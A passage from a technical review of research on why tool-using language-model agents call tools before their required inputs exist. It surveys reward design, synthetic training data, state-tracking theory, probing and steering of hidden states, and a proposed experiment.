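If the first check fails, the whole phase gets no reward. A prerequisite counts only if it succeeded in an earlier turn, so the model can't earn the last part of the reward by making a booking in the same turn as the search for an offer. The researchers also multiply the total by the quality of the final answer, so the model isn't rewarded for a tidy plan that doesn't solve the task.

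On the ToolBench benchmark, ParaAgent solved 59.9 per cent of tasks within two attempts. The best GPT-4.1 agent solved 55.5 per cent, and the best agent using the same Qwen3 model without this training solved 47.7 per cent. ParaAgent's advantage came from tasks that needed several tools. GPT-4.1 did better on single-tool tasks, which involve less coordination.

Removing the reward for planning and dependencies reduced ParaAgent's single-attempt success rate on ToolBench from 49.7 to 44.6 per cent and its average number of turns from 3.76 to 3.52. Based on this result, Yue and colleagues suggest that models break dependencies to save turns.

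The fall in turns is weak evidence for that explanation. When the researchers kept the reward but stopped multiplying it by the quality of the answer, the average number of turns fell further, to 3.43, although the model still earned credit for respecting dependencies. A model can also save turns by searching less or giving up sooner. Counting the calls that shared a turn with one of their prerequisites would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report that number.

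*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also describes a reward for completing the required steps in dependency order. In pilot runs, the model learned to write valid calls well before it could reliably choose the right tools, so it earned the reward for correct order too rarely to learn much from it. The researchers therefore added a separate reward for naming the right tools. For requests that need no tool, the model earns the full reward only if it makes no calls.

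### SAP: recording where each argument came from

In *SAP*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the examples a model learns from. Their software generates conversations in which every argument of every call has a recorded source.

| Recorded source | Example |
|---|---|
| The starting state of the environment | An account ID already in the database |
| An earlier tool result | A filename from a directory listing |
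| A new value from the user | The name for a new file |
| An earlier message from the user | An order number given two turns before |
| A replacement, if the planned source fails | A known contact's ID after a search finds nobody |

One language model plans the stages of the conversation and assigns the sources. A second fills in the arguments, and the software runs each call immediately, retrying any that fail. Once the calls work, a third model writes the user's messages to fit them.

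Some conversations also train the model to ask for a missing value. The software takes a working conversation and replaces a detail in the user's message with something vague, such as "that file" instead of "report.pdf". It removes the call from that turn and has the assistant ask which file the user means. The assistant makes the call only after the user answers in the next turn. ALFWorld contains no such examples.

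The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, also the student model in the distillation study, on about 9,000 conversations. Its average success rate on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose from 22.1 to 30.4 per cent, and on the tasks with a missing parameter from 15.5 to 24.5 per cent. On the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, the average rose from 32.2 to 35.1 per cent.

Training on the same amount of data generated without recorded sources gave a leaderboard average of only 24.0 per cent. A separate analysis of the generated data suggests why. Without recorded sources, 92 per cent of the conversations still ran successfully, slightly more than with them. But none of the arguments in those conversations came from an earlier tool result, compared with 29.5 per cent in the full version. Checking that the calls run therefore does not ensure that the training data contains dependencies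 between them.

Recording sources matters less for the missing-parameter tasks. The model still solved 21.5 per cent of them after training without source labels, and 22.5 per cent after training without the rewritten conversations. If there are 200 tasks, as the half-point steps in the scores suggest, the model solved about four fewer without the rewritten conversations. Most of the improvement seems to come from something that both reduced versions still had, perhaps more practice with similar tools. The software generates its training data in the same simulated environments as the benchmarks, though with different starting data and conversations.

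TRUST and SAP can be roughly compared on the missing-parameter tasks, where each method raised success by about 9 to 10 points over its baseline. Even the best of these models failed more than half the tasks. An agent can fail such a task by guessing the missing value, or by asking for it correctly and making an unrelated mistake later. Reviewing each call, as Kong and colleagues did, could separate these cases, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report how many failures were of each kind.

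## What behaviour and model internals show about state tracking

A premature call, such as a booking with the made-up offer number OF-10000, has at least four possible explanations. They predict different results when researchers change the interface or look inside the model.

Researchers usually study a model's internals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

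| Explanation | What a probe should read at the early call | What should reduce early calls |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent which values exist | "Offer available", or nothing clear | Repeating the known values |
| It represents them but doesn't use them | "Offer missing" | Making the record affect the choice of call |
| It misreads which tool needs what | "Offer missing", along with a wrong link between `book` and its inputs | Printing the dependencies |
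| It has learned to act instead of wait | "Offer missing" | Training examples in which waiting is correct |

A probe for missing values can't by itself distinguish between the explanations in the last three rows. These explanations can also overlap, because a habit of acting is one reason a record might go unused.

The behavioural evidence supports different explanations in different cases. The reminder test on FuncBenchGen points to poor tracking, and CostBench interprets its own results the same way, while the student model trained on household tasks seems to have learned a habit.

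### Checking one call is a lookup

Under the subset rule, data never disappears once the agent has obtained it. A call to tool T is then ready if

ready(T) = AND over every x in I(T) of (OR over every earlier message m of [m supplied x]).

For `book`, this means searching the earlier messages for an offer ID and a guest name. The searches don't depend on each other, so a program could run them all at once, and the formula has two levels of logic no matter how many turns the conversation has. This suits a transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, because its attention mechanism compares the current position with all earlier ones in parallel.

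Research on the limits of transformers mostly concerns states that keep changing. If someone hides a coin under one of three cups and repeatedly swaps the cups, the coin's final position depends on every swap and on their order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) used shuffling tasks like this and identified two methods that models learn. One combines the moves in groups, and the other first rules out some arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

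*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four classes by how variables change. The table adds a tool-use example for each class.

| Class | Example in code | Example in tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | Has any tool returned a hotel ID? |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Does the file exist, after several creations and deletions? |
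| Updated from its own value | `x = x + 5` | What is the running total after several charges? |
| Copied or swapped | `x, y = y, x` | Which document has which filename after several renames? |

The subset rule belongs in the first row. For each type of data, the model has to track one bit that can switch from "missing" to "available" but not back. The paper proves that a single attention layer with fixed numerical precision can do this over a sequence of any length. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in the last row at every length without writing out intermediate steps. This limit doesn't explain why a model would fail to track whether a tool has returned an offer number.

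The researchers also built a benchmark, StateBench, with up to 64,000 assignments per problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two classes. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Real tools sometimes create problems in the two harder classes, such as a long series of file renames, but most prerequisites in the benchmarks described earlier don't fall into those classes.

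A model can still fail at a lookup that its architecture allows. Small transformers trained directly on write-once problems with up to 256 assignments learned them but made mistakes on longer ones, some as soon as the problems exceeded the training length and others at about ten times that length. Small pretrained models scored almost perfectly on write-once problems in one text format but near chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet cells. A weak model could therefore miss a value in a long transcript or an unfamiliar result format.

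### Finding a route takes more steps

Working out how to reach an offer number in the first place is a different computation. If every tool needed just one input, each tool would be an arrow from one type of data to another, and finding a route would mean asking whether the arrows lead from the starting data to the goal. Computer scientists call this directed graph reachability. Most tools need several inputs, though, so each is better written as a rule:

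hotel ID AND dates AND number of guests → offer ID.

Rules of this form are Horn clauses. A program can solve the problem by starting with the data in the user's request, applying every rule whose inputs are all present, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. Deciding whether the goal ever appears is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. It is therefore thought to be hard to split into parts that run in parallel.

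Transformers are at a disadvantage in state tracking because their fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on each other before the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore compares them to circuits of limited depth. The limit matters less for small problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough to solve connectivity on graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. PlanBench-XL has only 56 types of data, fewer than the 128 points in the 32-layer case.

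Those figures show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also assume a plain graph, whereas an agent has to extract its graph from tool descriptions. They don't cover tools with several inputs. In practice, larger graphs are harder. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites studies in which frontier models were almost perfect on small graphs and transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew.

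Written reasoning can remove the limit by letting the model use each conclusion as input for the next. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the gain depends on how much the model writes. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model still cannot solve directed reachability under standard assumptions. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any finite state, including the swapped cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve everything in P, which includes Horn-clause inference. Tool results help in the same way, because each one adds a new fact to the transcript.

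However, an agent can avoid dependency violations without planning the whole sequence of calls. It could call any tool whose inputs it already has, read the result, and choose again. It would waste calls, as GPT-5.4 did on PlanBench-XL, but would never call a tool too early. Poor planning can therefore explain an unproductive call more easily than a premature one, unless the model also gets the tool's requirements wrong.

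Recognising a requirement can be hard in itself. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that agents succeeded on 85 to 96 per cent of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but on 29 to 53 per cent when the action depended on conditions that the instruction didn't mention.

### No running list of what is where

Early work on internal state used games. In 2023, researchers found that a model trained on Othello moves represented the board, and that editing this representation changed the model's predicted moves. Other researchers studied how language models connect an object with its container, but mostly in texts where nothing moved afterwards.

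Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added state changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their texts describe seven boxes, then objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes. Each text ends with the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue. The main model was CodeLlama-13B, from 2023.

The researchers tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of every box. They trained two sets of probes at the last word before the answer, one to read each object's location and the other to read whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects the text had mentioned, the location probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The probes for the named box were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

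The model apparently kept no running list. It gathered the relevant facts only when the text required them, and it processed several changes in parallel. If a tool-using model works the same way, it may not look for an offer number until it reaches the `offer_id` field, after it has already written the tool name `book`. Tang and colleagues didn't study tool calls, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain how a model could pass a test on its known values and still start a call too early.

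The model also handled removals crudely, marking a removed object as gone from every box, not just the one the sentence named. This caused no errors in the original test because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where this approach would fail.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
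| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text empties one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the "removed" mark from the hidden state restored the object to the model's answer in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations, which shows that the mark affects the answer. In the third, it did so in only 24 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's failures, probably because the model also had to get the order of events right. A similar flaw might make a coding agent treat `report.py` as missing after deleting a file of the same name in another folder.

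The signal at the box's name also weakened as more sentences followed. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps partly by breaking a long history into shorter stretches, so the signal weakens less.

### Better choices that the model doesn't make

The most direct evidence that agents hold information they don't use comes from Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks: crossing a five-by-five grid, where the agent discovers obstacles as it goes, and shopping on a simulated website. On the grid, the agents often went back and forth between the same positions, even though a probe could read the known part of the map from their hidden states very accurately.

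The researchers then trained probes to rank the available actions. A grid move counted as better if it left a shorter path to the goal. A shop click counted as better if it led to a better purchase on average when the model continued from there 40 times.

On the grid, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of states, depending on the model. The agent chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2 per cent. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40 to 44 per cent of states, and only the agent was right in 8 to 13 per cent.

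These gaps may overstate how much the models had worked out. The researchers trained the probe on correct rankings, so it could learn to combine facts that the model never combines itself. They therefore also changed the hidden states. Pushing them in the direction the probe uses had little consistent effect. A direction learned from how hidden states naturally differ between good and bad actions worked better, especially in later layers, and random changes of the same size didn't reproduce the effect.

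When the probe was used to select the preferred action and the second method to push the model towards it, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the grid rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The two larger models gained 6 and 9 percentage points. The study's closest equivalent to a dependency violation is an invalid action in the shop, such as clicking on an unavailable product. The rate of these actions fell from 9.7 to 6.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B but rose slightly for the other two models.

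Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar gap for unnecessary calls. They first recorded which tasks each of six models could solve without tools, then trained a probe to predict this before the model wrote anything. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models still made many calls on tasks they could solve alone. When the researchers used the probe's prediction to set the opening sentence of the model's answer, calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

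The probe may partly detect what a hard task looks like, since the hard tasks involved features such as enormous numbers and fictional people. It still scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But Sun and colleagues tested only whether a task needs a tool, which is a separate question from whether the tool's inputs exist.

They also found that asking a model to reason first can lower its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because it described the calls it would make but never made a valid one.

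### A default towards calling

If training teaches models to act instead of wait, they should have an internal tendency to call tools, which other signals have to hold back. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found such a tendency in Qwen3-8B. They compared pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, where "write" led to a tool call and "discuss" led to an ordinary reply. They averaged the difference in hidden states over 300 pairs and got a single direction that controlled whether the model called a tool.

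The prompt made calling a tool the model's default. With its usual instructions, tool schemas and format template, the model assigned a tool call a probability of 0.85 on neutrally worded tasks. Verbs such as "discuss" reduced this to 0.004. With the format template alone, the probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request. The tool schema made the model more sensitive to the wording.

The researchers then applied the same direction to phone-company conversations from τ²-bench. Adding it made the model start a tool call at 70 per cent of the points where it would have replied in text. Subtracting it prevented 37 per cent of calls. Random changes of the same size switched at most 1.5 per cent of decisions.

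Some of those text replies may have been questions to the customer, in which case the added call would have been premature. Gong and colleagues didn't check whether the calls had their required inputs. They also measured only the first token of an output, but the student trained on household tasks wrote its question first and the call afterwards. A test of the habit explanation would need to measure the same tendency just after the question.

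Choosing a tool may also be partly separate from filling in its arguments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed the hidden state just before a call and got eight models to name a target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs. Most of the target tools didn't suit the request. They tried to control an argument's value too, but failed. A model can evidently be pushed into naming a tool without a good reason to use it, but one method's failure on arguments doesn't prove that the two decisions are independent.

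Models also differ in how often they fill in values they don't have. In tests for *SilentProbe* (2026), models called a search service with 20 parameters, including a pagination cursor, which normally comes from an earlier page of results. Two models filled in a value they couldn't have had, and did so in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did. The value was equally unavailable to all seven, so the difference seems to reflect each model's tendency to fill empty fields more than the difficulty of the lookup.

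Training can change a model's behaviour without changing what it represents. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which small Qwen2.5 models acted in an environment with a hidden state and couldn't write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning taught them the local task, but a probe recovered the hidden state about as well after training as before. The household student might likewise have kept its ability to track what the customer had said, though its training method and task were different.

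### Probes that detect faulty calls

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested whether faulty tool calls can be detected from a model's hidden states. They gave 18 models 750 single-turn requests each and trained probes to separate correct calls from faulty ones, including calls with a missing parameter or a wrong value. After they excluded models with poor tool-calling accuracy, AUROC was above 0.80 in most layers for most of the remaining models, and higher for larger models. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, with AUROC above 0.75 for many models.

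These requests needed no result from an earlier call, so the errors weren't dependency violations of the kind FuncBenchGen counts. The probes read the last token of the finished call, which is too late to show what led the model to start it.

A probe's high score may also reflect information that is available without reading the hidden state. Wu and colleagues found that a program given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as a reading of the hidden state did. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), three measures based on Qwen2.5-7B's output detected errors better than the probe in all four conditions. A probe for missing inputs would need to beat both request-only and output-based baselines.

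### Looped models and dependent calls

Looped models offer a way to test whether more internal computation helps. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, while a looped one runs the same block of layers several times before it writes the token, which adds depth without adding parameters. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and can run them four times, the equivalent of 192 layers.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* compared looped and ordinary models on two kinds of task. The parallel tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard need several calls that don't depend on each other. NESTful, with 1,861 tasks, mostly needs calls that use earlier results.

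| Model | Training for tool use | Independent calls, one function | Independent calls, several functions | Dependent calls (NESTful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | The study's | 83.0% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | The study's | 67.5% | 55.5% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | The study's | 69.0% | 60.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | The study's | 2.5% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | The developer's | 87.5% | 88.5% | 29.2% |
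| Qwen3-8B | The developer's | 91.5% | 89.5% | 34.5% |

Ouro-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B were fine-tuned the same way and did about equally well on independent calls, but Ouro-1.4B solved twice as many of the dependent tasks. Ouro-2.6B did worse than Qwen3-8B on independent calls but slightly better on dependent ones. Both comparisons suggest that depth helps particularly with dependencies. Qwen3-4B, as trained in the study, is a poor baseline because it failed almost every task that needed several calls, dependent or not.

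The models also differ in their original training, and no ordinary version of Ouro exists for an exact comparison, so the researchers varied only the number of loops within Ouro. Its success on NESTful rose with more loops, but so did its success on independent calls.

In one NESTful task, the model had to find the highest power of two that divides 100 and pass it to another function. With two loops, Ouro-1.4B called the second function first, using 100 from the request, which is a dependency violation. With three loops, it called the functions in the right order and passed the first result to the second. With one loop, it produced no readable call, so part of the improvement from more loops is in basic competence.

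In NESTful, the model writes the whole sequence of calls in one output, with references in place of results, so it never has to wait for a result or search a long transcript for one. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model can work out what each tool needs. This fits the theory, in which finding a route takes many steps and checking a single call takes few. The experiment provides little evidence on whether more depth would stop a model from booking before it has an offer.

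### The missing experiment

None of these studies examined the model's hidden states during a premature call to see whether they represented the missing input as missing. Such an experiment needs a model that has accessible hidden states and makes enough mistakes to study. Llama-3.1-8B, which made the most dependency violations on CostBench, would qualify.

The researchers would first need pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the value exists. In the hotel example, one version of the availability check would return OF-77310 and the other would report that the hotel is full. The request, the tools and the number of turns would be the same, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the topic or the length of the conversation. Testing the probe on tools absent from its training data would show whether it detects availability in general or just phrases like "no rooms".

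The probe should read the hidden state at two points, just before the model writes `book` and just before it fills in `offer_id`. If it read "missing" at both, the model would have had the information in time but not used it. If it wrongly read "available" at both, the model would have failed to track whether the ID existed. If it read nothing clear before `book` but "missing" before `offer_id`, the model would have registered the missing ID only after starting the call, as the box experiments suggest it might. In that case, allowing `null` in the field could prevent many false bookings.

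A second probe should read which inputs the model associates with `book`. Asking the model directly, in a copy of the run, would help check both probes but would not replace them, because the question might prompt a lookup that the model hadn't made.

The researchers would then have to change the hidden state to test whether it affects what the model does. They could copy the state from the version with no rooms into the version with an offer and see whether the model stops booking. Copying in the other direction should produce more premature calls. The habit explanation would gain support if neither change had more effect than a random one, but weakening the general tendency to call tools made the model wait.
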